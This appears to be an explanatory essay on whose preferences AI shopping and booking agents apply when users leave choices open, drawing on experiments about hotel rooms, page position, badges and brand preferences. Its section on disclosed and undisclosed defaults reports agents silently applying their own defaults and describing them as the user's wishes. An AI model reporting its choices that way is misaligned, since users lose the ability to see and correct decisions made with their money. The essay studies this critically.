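# Whose values AI agents act on when they choose for people

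## What does it mean for an agent to choose on someone's behalf?

An AI agent is a large language model that can act, for example by opening web pages, filling a shopping basket, sending an offer or paying. People who give an agent a task also leave it the small decisions involved. A delegated choice is one the agent makes for the user without asking about that choice. The practice is still new. Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Businesses are preparing for wider use, and in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets.

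Suppose a user writes, "Buy me running shoes, size 9, under $120." The shop's page shows eight pairs. Two cost too much and one does not come in size 9. The agent will buy one of the remaining five, though the user gave no reason to prefer any of them. One is the cheapest, another has the best reviews, a third uses recycled material, a fourth carries a "Sponsored" label, and the fifth is at the top left of the page.

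Kireyev (2026), who tested how 28 language models choose hotel rooms in *PriceBench*, observes that a hotel request with a budget cap and a minimum star rating also typically leaves several listings that qualify. The model then chooses among them according to its own preferences for price, quality and brand.

### What fills the gap

The choice depends partly on the user's stated preferences (the size, the $120) and on the agent's guesses from past orders, earlier conversation, or the user's age and job. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) points out that an agent never observes what a person truly wants and has only stand-ins like these.

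Whatever the user doesn't specify depends on other influences. The model has default preferences, which are the options it tends to choose when its instructions don't settle the matter. The order of the options on the page, their badges and the length of their descriptions also affect the choice. The operator, the business that deploys the agent, writes standing instructions that the user may never see, perhaps to favor a house brand. The developer, the company that trained the model, also set rules for its behavior. Reusens, Goethals and Martens treat this arrangement as a principal–agent problem, the economists' term for delegation to someone who has different information and possibly different aims.

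A single purchase cannot show which of these influences affected the choice. If the agent buys the recycled pair, it may have remembered that the user cycles to work, it may favor green products for every user, or it may have chosen that listing because it had the longest description. Researchers therefore repeat the errand many times, varying one thing at random and holding the rest fixed.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store with eight listings in two rows of four. Their standard prompt deliberately leaves the choice open: the agent should "use your best judgment about what would work well for a typical person". For each kind of product, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions, assigning badges at random, and slightly raising or lowering prices, ratings and review counts. The shuffling is unrelated to a product's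 merits, so if the agent picks a stapler more often when it is in the top row, the row caused the difference. This is called a position effect.

Researchers can measure the other influences in the same way. They keep the page and change the request to find the effect of the user's words, or change the standing instructions to find the effect of the operator's. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) used a prompt about hotel rooms that described access to the hotel club at some length, including its breakfast and evening cocktails. When they cut the description and mentioned only the access itself, the extra price that Llama 3.3 70B would accept for the club fell from about HK$1,874 to HK$864 a night.

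The developer's influence is the hardest to isolate. Outside researchers can swap one model for another, but the two models differ in size, training data and training method at once. Kireyev acknowledges this problem with the *PriceBench* comparisons and adds that companies do not consistently disclose how they trained their models.

### Turning choices into prices

Most of these experiments need a way to turn thousands of picks into a statement of what the agent cares about. The usual tool is the conditional logit model, which economists have applied to human shoppers since the 1970s. It gives each listing a score, called its utility:

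V = b(price) × price + b(rating) × rating + b(recycled) × recycled + b(first) × first slot

Here "recycled" and "first slot" are 1 if the listing has the feature and 0 if it does not. Each b is a coefficient, a weight that shows how strongly the feature pulls. The chance that the agent picks listing j out of eight is then

P(j) = exp(V of j) ÷ [exp(V of 1) + exp(V of 2) + … + exp(V of 8)]

where exp(V) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power V. A higher score means a better chance, though never a certainty. The researcher observes the picks and lets a computer find the coefficients that make those picks most probable.

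The element of chance needs explaining because many experiments run the model at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. In their hotel study, Reusens and colleagues interpret this element as everything that varies from one pair of rooms to the next and that the score leaves out, not as a tendency for the model to change its answer when asked the same question twice.

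Willingness to pay follows from the coefficients. It is the extra price that exactly cancels the appeal of a feature:

willingness to pay = −b(feature) ÷ b(price)

The minus sign is there because the price coefficient is normally negative. The following numbers are invented, to show the arithmetic for the shoes.

| Feature | Invented coefficient | Worth to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price, per dollar | −0.04 | |
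| Recycled material | 0.6 | $15 |
| Half a star more in the rating | 1.0 | $25 |
| First slot on the page | 0.8 | $20 |

If eight pairs of shoes are identical and we ignore their position, the agent has a 12.5% chance of choosing each one. If one pair is made from recycled material at the same price, its chance rises to exp(0.6) ÷ [exp(0.6) + 7], or about 21%. Raising its price by $15 brings the chance back to 12.5%, which is what a willingness to pay of $15 means. The last row of the table shows a problem for the user, since this imaginary agent would spend $20 more of the user's money on a pair just because it came first.

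Why divide at all, when the coefficients already show what matters? Because their size mixes two things, what the agent prefers and how consistently it chooses. Double every number in the table and the recycled pair's chance goes from 21% to 32%, yet recycling is still worth $15. Kireyev calls the size of the coefficients decisiveness and takes the ratio in order to strip it out. Otherwise a model that picks reliably would appear to care more about everything than a model that picks almost at random. (*PriceBench* uses the logarithm of price, so a dollar matters less on an expensive room; Kireyev therefore states the dollar values at a reference rate of $250 a night.)

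The method works only if the agent reads the options and trades price against something else. Five of Kireyev's 28 models took the first listing so regularly that their choices revealed no usable preferences. When Reusens and colleagues told Gemini 3.1 Pro that the user was a student traveling on the tightest possible budget, the model took the cheaper room every time, which left no trade-off to estimate. When they described a business traveler whose company was paying, and added three past choices of the more expensive room, the price coefficient came out positive, meaning that a higher price made the model more likely to choose a room. A willingness to pay computed from that coefficient has no sensible meaning. The ratio can be unreliable even in ordinary cases, because dividing by an uncertain price coefficient close to zero can produce almost any result, a problem Carson and Czajkowski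 (2019) showed in this widely used calculation.

The dollar figures also change with the wording of the task. In *PriceBench*, Gemma 2 9B would pay $70 for one more point in a hotel's review score, but $215 when the prompt included a mild description of the client. Phi-4 Mini's figure fell from $1,020 to $147 when Kireyev asked it to reason before answering. The ranking of the models changed less than the amounts did, so the figures are more reliable for comparing agents on the same prompt than for predicting what any of them will spend.

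### Measuring fidelity

How much an agent is willing to pay does not show whether the user would agree to pay that amount. Fidelity is how closely an agent's choices match those the user would make or endorse. Measuring it requires a standard outside the agent, and researchers have tried several.

One is a set of options with a single right answer. Allouah and colleagues asked for a certain color or brand, or a price within a budget, and arranged the page so that only one listing qualified. They also showed listings that were identical except that one had a slightly better rating. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the listing rated 0.1 stars higher in 28.7% of trials, and GPT-4.1 failed in about 15%. The results of such tests are hard to dispute, and the tests catch agents that cannot read a page properly. But they work only because the researchers removed every question of taste, so an agent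 could pass them all and still buy shoes the user dislikes. Allouah and colleagues acknowledge that shopping has no single "right" product.

Another approach gives the person and the agent the same pairs of options and counts how often they choose the same one. This brings the person's tastes back into the assessment. However, choosing at random would match the person half the time, and a plain percentage counts a disagreement over shoelaces as much as one over a mattress. The approach also treats the person's choices as the standard, though people don't always choose what they say they want.

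Researchers can also ask users whether they are satisfied, or judge whether the purchase met the need. In fall 2026 Visa sent 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. According to Wahba, 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that matched the shopper's needs or at least in a suitable suggestion. Many agents misread the shopper or did not know what to ask, for example whether the TV had to work for gaming. This kind of measure stays close to what people care about, but it doesn't account for the options the agent passed over. A user who is happy with a $110 pair may never learn that an equally good pair was available for $80.

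Economists have estimated what hotel guests pay for a view or a minibar, so an agent's choices can also be compared with those of the average person. Reusens and colleagues compare their models with guests of a Hong Kong hotel, but they use the human figures to give a sense of scale, not as the correct answer. That seems right, because an agent that matched the average guest exactly would still be wrong for most guests.

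### Values, and how closely they must match

Some studies examine what a person values in general rather than which products they prefer, and many of them use terms from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Schwartz (2022) summarizes values as desirable goals that serve as standards across situations and that each person ranks differently. The theory lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone). They form a circle in which neighboring values are compatible and opposite values conflict. One axis contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts self-enhancement with self-transcendence. The evidence comes from 82 countries. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) reports that individuals differ substantially in their priorities,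 while the averages of most societies are similar. A model could therefore match a society's average priorities and still misjudge those of the person it is choosing for.

The scheme gives researchers a compact way to write a value profile, a description of what matters to one person. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) sets self-direction against security and universalism against power, and observes which value prevails in a conversation. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gives web agents a value along with a task. Universalism led them to organic products, and tradition led them to family-owned businesses. However, the value terms are broad, and some models took a brand's durability as a sign of universalism, a connection that not everyone who holds that value would accept.

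A good delegate need not share the user's values, according to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). People entrust their savings to advisers whose fees they would rather not pay, and their health to doctors who give their case less thought than they would like. They are often right to do so, because the delegate knows more. Herrmann and colleagues weigh how well the delegate's values match the user's, how accurate its beliefs are, and its reach, meaning the options available to it but not to the user.

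In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 with equal chance, and Alice may open it or leave it. Opening is worth 2 to her on average, so she always opens it when she chooses for herself. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he decides, but his own payoff from opening is Alice's plus 4 or minus 3, and she does not know which. If he learns that the box holds either −5 or 8, opening is worth 1.5 to Alice on average, but Bob will refuse if his payoff is 3 lower than hers. Across all cases, his decisions give her an average of about 1.92, slightly less than the 2 she gets by always opening, so she should keep the choice.

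In the other example, the box holds −$400, $25, $100 or $225. Opening it loses money on average, so Alice alone never opens it and earns nothing. Bob can again rule out one value. He cares about the square root of each gain or loss, while Alice cares about the dollar amount, but his decisions would still earn her about $23 a box on average. Herrmann and colleagues also charge Alice a $50 fee and conclude that she should delegate anyway. Her average earnings do not support that conclusion, since the fee is more than twice the gain. With a $5 fee, delegating would leave her better off even though Bob's values differ from hers.

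This holds for particular kinds of decision. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a user could trust an agent with every possible decision only if the user would come to share its preferences on learning what it believes and wants. The proof assumes that both user and agent maximize expected utility in a consistent way. They grant that neural networks rarely do, and think that real systems make the problem harder. So a user might sensibly let an agent biased toward expensive brands buy running shoes, if searching forty shops saves more than the bias costs, but refuse to let it choose a pension.

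## What does an agent prefer when the user has not said?

In a February 2026 hotel study, Reusens and colleagues gave models choices but no information about the user, then used the models' decisions to put a price on their default preferences.

### What models would pay for a hotel room

Reusens and colleagues took their room features from an earlier survey of guests at a medium-sized hotel in Hong Kong. A room could have a city or a harbor view, be on the 10th, 18th or 26th floor, and cost from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night. It could also come with access to the hotel club, wine and beer in the free minibar, a smartphone for the guest, and free cancellation up to 24 hours ahead. These features combine into 480 rooms, which the researchers paired at random into 240 dilemmas. The researchers told the model that the user relied on it to make all their decisions, and required it to answer A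 or B.

The researchers estimated each model's willingness to pay from its 240 picks, then swapped rooms A and B and repeated the test to check for position effects. The table shows both sets of estimates in Hong Kong dollars per night, next to the guests' values from the earlier survey.

| Feature | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
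| Access to the club | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |

The guests would pay most for the view. All three models gave the most weight to club access, and they gave the view much less weight than free cancellation, which hardly mattered to the guests. Suppose two rooms differ only in that one is refundable and costs HK$400 more. The average guest would take the cheaper room. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o would usually choose the refundable one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would be about equally likely to choose either. A user who only asked for a room would not know which of these preferences the agent was applying.

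Default preferences differ between agents, so a user cannot assume that agents in general lean toward spending more. In *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*, web agents given no values leaned toward cheap and highly rated goods. In the mock store of Allouah and colleagues, the same products had different market shares depending on the model.

Part of the gap between models and guests may come from the length of the descriptions, which affected the value of the view as well as the club. When Reusens and colleagues added famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets to the description of the harbor view, its value almost doubled for Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than quadrupled for the other two models. When the researchers paraphrased the dilemmas, Gemini's values changed little, but some of Llama's turned negative.

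The researchers then added information about the user, which changed the values substantially. After three past choices of the more expensive room, the price the models would pay for club access rose 6.4-fold for Llama, 8.5-fold for GPT-4o and 10-fold for Gemini. Three past choices of the cheaper room generally lowered the values. A single clear example of choosing the cheaper room had a less consistent effect, lowering every value for Llama and Gemini but raising five of the six for GPT-4o.

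Short descriptions of the user had even stronger effects. For a business traveler whose company was paying, Llama's choices put the value of club access at HK$9,746, GPT-4o's at HK$12,730 and Gemini's at HK$92,562. Room prices in the experiment never differed by more than HK$1,600, so price had almost no effect on these choices. For a student on a tight budget, Llama and GPT-4o took the cheaper room in more than 95% of the dilemmas. Real guests differ much less. In the earlier survey, business travelers valued club access at HK$513 and leisure travelers at HK$411.

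The prompt described a company that wanted the stay to be "as comfortable as possible" and a student who wanted to travel "as budget-friendly as possible", so a model that took these phrases literally would make extreme choices. But people do talk this way, and Reusens and colleagues point out that even a student may want a refundable room that costs slightly more, since it could save money later. A few words about the user can lead a model to replace its default preferences with an exaggerated version of the user's.

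### Preferences for familiar names

Training also gives a model knowledge about the names it encounters on a page. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, February 2026) tests whether models favor information or products because of the source attached to them, which the paper calls a latent source preference. The study covers 12 fairly small models, released in 2024 or 2025 by six providers.

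In the shopping version of a controlled test, Khan and colleagues showed each model the same product on two e-commerce platforms, with the same price and description, and had it choose which one to buy. They compared 70 platforms this way and calculated how often each one won. If the name made no difference, every platform would win about half its comparisons. The win rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points for Phi-4, 18 for GPT-4.1 Mini, about 1 for Llama 3.1 8B and zero for Qwen2.5 1.5B. A model that always took the first listing would also have a spread of zero, so that score does not prove good judgment. Still, the larger models generally had stronger preferences, which suggests that the much larger models behind today's agents have them too.

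Some of these preferences are reasonable. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97% of comparisons for electronics but only 51% for groceries. A shopper who knows nothing about two stores might also go by reputation. But users can't easily find out what an agent prefers, even by asking it. When Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 Nano to rank the platforms directly, the platforms' win rates had a standard deviation of 24 points, but when it chose between products, the standard deviation was under 4.

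It is unclear where these preferences come from. Khan and colleagues compared two models built from the same Llama base, one trained by Meta to follow instructions and the other trained on reasoning produced by DeepSeek-R1. For political news outlets, the spread was 19 points in the first model and 4 points in the second. Later training can evidently change a preference, but the comparison doesn't show that either company intended the result.

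Khan and colleagues also tried to get models to set these preferences aside. They collected news coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that presents one article each from the left, the center and the right on every event, and asked models to pick the article that best met journalistic standards. Most of the larger models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and when the researchers swapped the outlets' names among the articles, the choices shifted with the names. One version of the prompt included the instruction "Do not be swayed by your preconceived notions about certain news sources", but this did little to reduce the preference and sometimes strengthened it.

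In a second case study, models chose among Amazon sellers offering the same product, using nearly 60,000 product listings from France, Germany and the United States. Instructions worked much better here. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48.4% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to choose by price, which is still low for a comparison of numbers on a page. Telling it to choose by delivery speed raised its choice of the fastest seller from 53.9% to 69.3%. The smallest models did not respond to the instructions at all.

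Khan and colleagues attribute the difference to the instructions, which asked the model to give more weight to something in the Amazon study and to ignore a preference of its own in the news study. "Choose by price" gives the model a criterion it can check against the listing, while "don't be swayed" removes one reason for choosing without adding anything as definite. The model still has to judge journalistic standards, and an outlet's reputation may influence that judgment.

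That seems plausible, but the two studies differ in other ways. Most Amazon sellers are unknown, so the models probably had little preference to overcome. Khan and colleagues did not test whether a model can ignore a famous seller's name, or whether it would follow an instruction to favor a particular newspaper. Users who care about price can say so, but they have no reason to mention certain stores if they don't know that the agent favors them. Hiding the names would remove the influence, but it would also remove information that some users want the agent to consider.

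### When a ranking does not settle the question

Even when a user has stated many preferences, those preferences may not imply an answer to the question at hand. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (Hosseini, Khanna and Wang, August 2026) tests whether GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS 120B can tell when they do not.

One test uses a random ranking of items and a set of matched questions, only some of which can be answered from the ranking. A question can be made unanswerable by cutting off the end of the ranking and asking about an item that was removed, or by keeping the full ranking and asking about combinations of items.

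In one version, a person likes pizza most, followed by sushi, burgers, jambalaya and tiramisu. This ranking doesn't settle whether they would prefer a meal of sushi and tiramisu or one of burgers and jambalaya. It would do so only if we could pair each dish in one meal with a dish in the other so that one meal won or tied every pair. No such pairing exists, because sushi ranks above both dishes in the other meal and tiramisu ranks below both.

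Knowing how a user ranks individual dishes does not always determine which combination they would prefer. Two invented diners, Ana and Ben, both rank sushi first, then burgers, jambalaya and tiramisu. They must choose between sushi with tiramisu and burgers with jambalaya. Ana gives the four dishes 9, 4, 3 and 1 points, so she prefers the sushi meal by 10 to 7. Ben gives them 9, 8, 7 and 1, so he prefers the burger meal by 15 to 10. If the choice were between sushi with jambalaya and burgers with tiramisu, both would choose the first, because they prefer sushi to burgers and jambalaya to tiramisu.

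GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B answered every food question correctly when the ranking determined the answer. When the ranking did not, GPT-5.2 never answered that it couldn't decide, and GPT-OSS 120B did so in 2% of 60 cases. In the tests with all four models, which used labels such as "C9" instead of dishes, no model gave that answer more than 20% of the time for any type of ranking, even when the prompt offered it as an option.

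The models nearly always chose the bundle containing the highest-ranked item. This rule is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the first letter counts before any other. All four models always took one high-ranked item over a bundle of lower-ranked ones, even when that bundle contained about 20 items. An agent that shops by this rule could give up 20 things the user wants in order to get one they like slightly better.

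Models were better at detecting that an item was missing from the ranking than at detecting that the answer didn't follow from a ranking with nothing missing. In the food version, GPT-5.2 detected the missing item in 42% of cases and GPT-OSS 120B in 33%.

Offering a multiple-choice answer such as "there is not enough information to decide" helped on some tasks but could also lower accuracy on answerable questions. One test gave the preferences as a long list of pairwise comparisons. In its densest version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized none of the unanswerable questions without the option and all of them with it. But it also began to choose the option when the comparisons did settle the matter, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 33%. Letting the models write code didn't help with the bundles either, since they wrote the lexicographic rule into their programs.

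The question "which does the person prefer?" could be read as a request for a best guess, and the favorite dish is a decent basis for one. That reading supports the rule, but it doesn't explain why the models so rarely labeled their answers as guesses.

### Is a default harmless?

An agent asked to order dinner has to pick a meal even if it can't tell which one the user would like. For some errands, such defaults are harmless, because someone has to choose and the user left it to the agent. For example, if two staplers cost the same and the user doesn't mind which one arrives, neither choice is a mistake, and asking would waste the user's time.

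But this assumes that people leave out only what they don't care about. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that omissions are not random and that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. A vegetarian, for example, may forget to tell the agent about their diet because everyone at home already knows.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied such omissions in research requests. They collected three junior researchers' conversations with a research agent over two weeks and identified the questions that the researchers rephrased after seeing an answer. Of these 203 questions, 176 ended up with information that the first version lacked. The missing information included the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of the 176, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%.

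Wen and colleagues then removed details of these kinds from existing test questions and gave both versions to three agents, including GPT-5.4 with search tools. The answers to the vaguer questions met the original need significantly less well, which is partly unavoidable, since no agent can reliably guess a detail it never received. The agents' search terms also drew less on the user's words and more on what the models had learned in training. Yet the citations supported the answers about as well as before, which is more worrying because a user could read a report without noticing that it answered a slightly different question.

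Sometimes the user has not yet formed a preference. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that people often form their preferences while looking at the options, and that an agent should therefore help them do this. In its tests, the models recommended items well when given the full preferences at the start, but none did as well when it had to establish them through conversation. So asking more questions does not fully solve the problem. But having no preference yet is different from being indifferent, because the user might have formed one if they had seen the options the agent passed over.

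A model also applies the same defaults to many users. If it overvalues refundable rooms, it wastes money for everyone who doesn't mention cancellation, while a human assistant with the same bias wastes only one employer's money. In *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory*, Reusens and colleagues point out that individual agents' choices add up to market demand. Many of the agents' quirks would cancel out in that total if each agent had different ones. Khan and colleagues found that models with strong source preferences largely favor the same sources, so a little-known store may not benefit when users switch models.

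The need to choose something does not justify any particular choice. The hotel agent could take the cheapest room that qualifies, copy the average guest, pick at random or ask the user. Each of these defaults has drawbacks, but there is no special reason to prefer the model's untested taste. The case for leaving the choice to the model is strongest when the options are about equally good, the purchase is easy to reverse, and the user can see what the agent assumed.

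### Disclosed and undisclosed defaults

An agent could report, "You didn't mention cancellation, so I paid HK$400 more for a refundable room." It could also describe the same booking as "the room that best fits your needs." From the first report, the user learns which part of the decision was not theirs and can object. The second presents the model's default as the user's wish. Hosseini and colleagues warn that shopping agents may take actions the user never authorized and present them as the user's preferences.

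Their results suggest that it is common. They scored a response as correct only if it recognized that the ranking left the question open, so they also checked how many responses at least stated the lexicographic rule as an assumption. No model did so in more than 17% of cases, and between 70% and 100% of responses, depending on the model, applied the rule without saying so.

Results for newer models on everyday tasks are more mixed. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) gave 18 models 86 tasks, such as planning a trip, with a simulated user who could answer questions. The larger GPT and Claude models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, tended to state their assumptions when information was missing. Qwen and Google models more often filled the gap without asking or saying so. The paper gives the example of a user without a car who books accommodation from a travel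 plan and only then discovers that the plan assumes they have one.

The two studies do not necessarily conflict. Song and colleagues tested later models, and a missing fact, such as whether a traveler has a car, is easier to notice than a ranking that doesn't settle a question. A model can disclose an assumption only if it detects that it is making one, so the defaults that are hardest to detect, such as a preference for a familiar store, are the least likely to appear in the agent's report.

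Users can't fully rely on instructions or on a model's description of itself. Song and colleagues told two Gemma 4 models to handle missing information in the way each model used least often. The larger model then did so 11.6% of the time, up from 1.6%, while the smaller one stayed at 1.6%. When the researchers asked 14 models to describe their own habits, the answers matched the models' most common behavior on only about half of the 23 habits studied.

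An undisclosed default may also affect later purchases. The refundable room becomes part of the user's booking history, and the next agent may read that history as evidence of what the user likes. In the hotel study, three past choices raised the value of club access at least sixfold, so a few unexamined defaults could give an agent a strong but mistaken view of the user's preferences. Reusens and colleagues supplied the past choices themselves, so their experiment does not show how often this happens.

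## How much do page position, badges and search effort decide the choice?

When several products fit a request, the store has some influence over which one the user gets, because it orders the listings, awards badges, and determines how hard it is to find details such as a package's weight. Allouah and colleagues measured the effects of order and badges in their mock store, ACES (Agentic e-CommercE Simulator). The figures here come from the October 2025 version of their paper. The ACM Web Conference published a revised version in 2026.

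The store sells eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, with eight Amazon listings for each. An agent receives a screenshot of the whole page, explains its reasoning and adds one product to the basket. It can't scroll, open a product's page or read a review. Allouah and colleagues kept the store this simple because web agents often fail at longer tasks for reasons unrelated to their product preferences, such as trouble with scrolling.

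The researchers closely studied Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran all three without step-by-step reasoning because it slows an agent down.

The models tended to buy different products. The researchers shuffled the products' positions on the page 1,000 times for each kind of product and changed nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire in 45% of the trials with fitness watches, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought it in about 25%. Some brands, such as Amazon Basics and Arrow among the staplers, sold nothing. Because the positions were shuffled, these differences come from the products and the models, not the layout.

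### Can the agent read the page?

An agent may buy a poor product because it weighs things differently from the user, or because it misreads the page. The tests with a single right answer help separate these explanations. When the prompt named a budget, a brand or a color, the newest models almost never failed, except that Claude Sonnet 4 missed the requested color in 3.8% of trials.

The models made more mistakes when they had to identify the better option themselves. In one test, eight listings were identical except that one cost 1% less. Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it in 63.7% of trials, GPT-4o in 25.8% and GPT-4.1 in 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in 1% or fewer. With a 10% discount, GPT-4.1's failures fell to 1.2%, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 still failed in about a third of trials.

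GPT-4o overlooked a rating advantage of 0.1 stars in 71.7% of trials, while Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. At the time, OpenAI's Operator and Google's Project Mariner used these models to shop on the web for real people.

Allouah and colleagues read the explanations that came with the wrong choices. In some, the model treated all eight listings as the same. In others, it identified the best listing and then bought a different one without giving a reason. In still others, it rejected the lower price as a probable display error or out of preference for the "standard" price. A model that read the listings more accurately could still make this last kind of mistake. Most users would rather try to pay the lower price and see if it works.

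Many of these mistakes cost the user little. Missing a 1% discount on a $10 tube of toothpaste, for example, costs ten cents. When the researchers drew prices at random with a typical spread of 30 cents, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest listing in 12.6% of trials, compared with 0.8% when the typical spread was a fifth of the average price. Claude Sonnet 4 improved less, from 8.3% to 4.3%. With the wider spread, missing the cheapest washing machine would cost the user a substantial amount.

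### What is a place on the page worth?

Allouah and colleagues fitted the logit model to their randomized pages, with coefficients for the row and the column. From these we can calculate how often the listing in each position would be chosen if all eight were otherwise identical. Without a position effect, every figure in this table would be 12.5%.

| Place on the page | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
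|---|---|---|---|
| Top row, column 1 | 11% | 37% | 13% |
| Top row, column 2 | 27% | 12% | 8% |
| Top row, column 3 | 23% | 12% | 20% |
| Top row, column 4 | 15% | 12% | 17% |
| Bottom row, column 1 | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Bottom row, column 2 | 8% | 4% | 6% |
| Bottom row, column 3 | 7% | 4% | 14% |
| Bottom row, column 4 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

All three models favor the top row, but they favor different columns. GPT-4.1 strongly favors the top left corner, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right half of the page. A store therefore can't put its best offer in one place that suits every agent.

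A preference for the top row could be reasonable, because real stores often put popular or relevant products first and the agent can't know that this store shuffles them. The same reasoning doesn't explain the preferences among columns. If position were a sign of quality, the top left corner should be the best place for a product with every model, but with Claude Sonnet 4 it is the worst place in the top row.

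The table compares the effects of different page positions, but it doesn't predict how often a model would choose each position if the listings were identical. In the rating test, eight listings were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. Claude Sonnet 4's coefficients predict that it would choose the higher-rated listing about 19% of the time, but it did so 71% of the time. The logit model allows for many unmeasured differences between products, and a small advantage has a much larger effect on the choice when those differences are absent.

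We can also express a position effect as a price, much like the willingness to pay for a hotel room. The study uses the logarithm of price, so the result is a percentage:

price ratio = exp[b(top row) ÷ −b(price)]

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the top-row coefficient is 0.344 and the price coefficient is −2.190, so a top-row position offsets a price exp(0.344/2.190) ≈ 1.17 times as high. The model is therefore as likely to choose a stapler for $23.40 in the top row as the same stapler for $20 directly below. For Claude Sonnet 4, the equivalent top-row price is about $42.50.

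Allouah and colleagues ran the experiment in early August 2025 and repeated it in late September. They then added an instruction not to be influenced by position. In a further version, they kept that instruction and added the sentence "The user is price sensitive." The next table shows the same calculation for each set of coefficients.

| Extra price that the top row offsets | August | September | Told to ignore position | Also told the user is price sensitive |
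|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 113% | 105% | 80% | 11% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 97% | 75% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 40% | 23% | −3% |

The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash more than doubled in under two months, though neither the store nor the model's name had changed. The figures for the other two models stayed about the same.

Telling the models to ignore position did little to reduce its effect. Allouah and colleagues report a significant reduction only for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4's top-row coefficient also fell, from 1.250 to 1.039, a drop of more than three times its standard error, so the instruction probably had a small effect there too. A user who asked for impartiality would still have an agent that pays up to 80% more for a product in the top row.

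The sentence about price sensitivity helped far more, mostly because it made price matter more. GPT-4.1's price coefficient went from −1.586 to −9.243, while its top-row coefficient fell only from 1.076 to 0.616. A place in the top row still raised a listing's odds by about 85%. That could decide between two staplers at nearly the same price but could no longer outweigh a large price difference, so the layout's influence cost the user less.

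The largest percentages are less certain. The researchers varied prices at random, and about 95% of the prices fell between 0.56 and 1.8 times the original. A premium of 113% lies outside that range, so that estimate depends on the fitted curve holding where there are few data.

The percentages also look large partly because these models give ratings so much weight relative to price. By the same coefficients, moving a listing to the top row has the same effect as raising its rating by a quarter of a star for Claude Sonnet 4, an eighth of a star for GPT-4.1 and about 0.06 stars for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a listing in the bottom row can make up for its position with a slightly better rating. Allouah and colleagues add that the models' sensitivity to price is broadly similar to published estimates for human shoppers.

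### Badges and data feeds

The researchers also randomly attached labels that said "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick", or warned that only a few items remained. They then repeated the experiment without a web page, giving the agent the eight products as a plain list of data with each product's title, price, rating, number of reviews and labels, but no images. Stores may increasingly serve agents this way, since software can use a data feed more easily than a page designed for people.

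The table starts with a listing that has a 10% chance of being chosen and shows its chance after a single change, first on the page and then in the data feed.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% / 5.4% | 8.0% / 1.8% | 7.9% / 8.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% / 58.4% | 19.9% / 55.6% | 42.6% / 72.7% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% / 22.7% | 20.3% / 25.7% | 16.0% / 16.4% |

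The scarcity warning, meant to hurry human shoppers, had no clear effect on Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 when they saw the page. It made Gemini 2.5 Flash slightly less likely to buy.

All three models avoided sponsored listings on the page, although nobody had told them to. Advertising can still help a seller, because a sponsored listing usually gets a better place as well. Suppose a seller whose listing has a 10% chance of being chosen in the bottom row pays for the place directly above it and has to carry the "sponsored" label. According to the coefficients, the chance rises to about 25% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 20% with GPT-4.1. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it rises only to 11%, because the row has less effect on that model's choices.

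It is harder to judge whether an agent should follow the "Overall Pick" badge. In a real store, the badge may summarize information the agent can't see, such as how often customers return the product, so following it can be sensible. But the store decides which products get the badge, and may do so partly for its own profit. In the experiment, the badge carried no information, and Gemini 2.5 Flash would still have accepted a price 138% higher for a product that had it.

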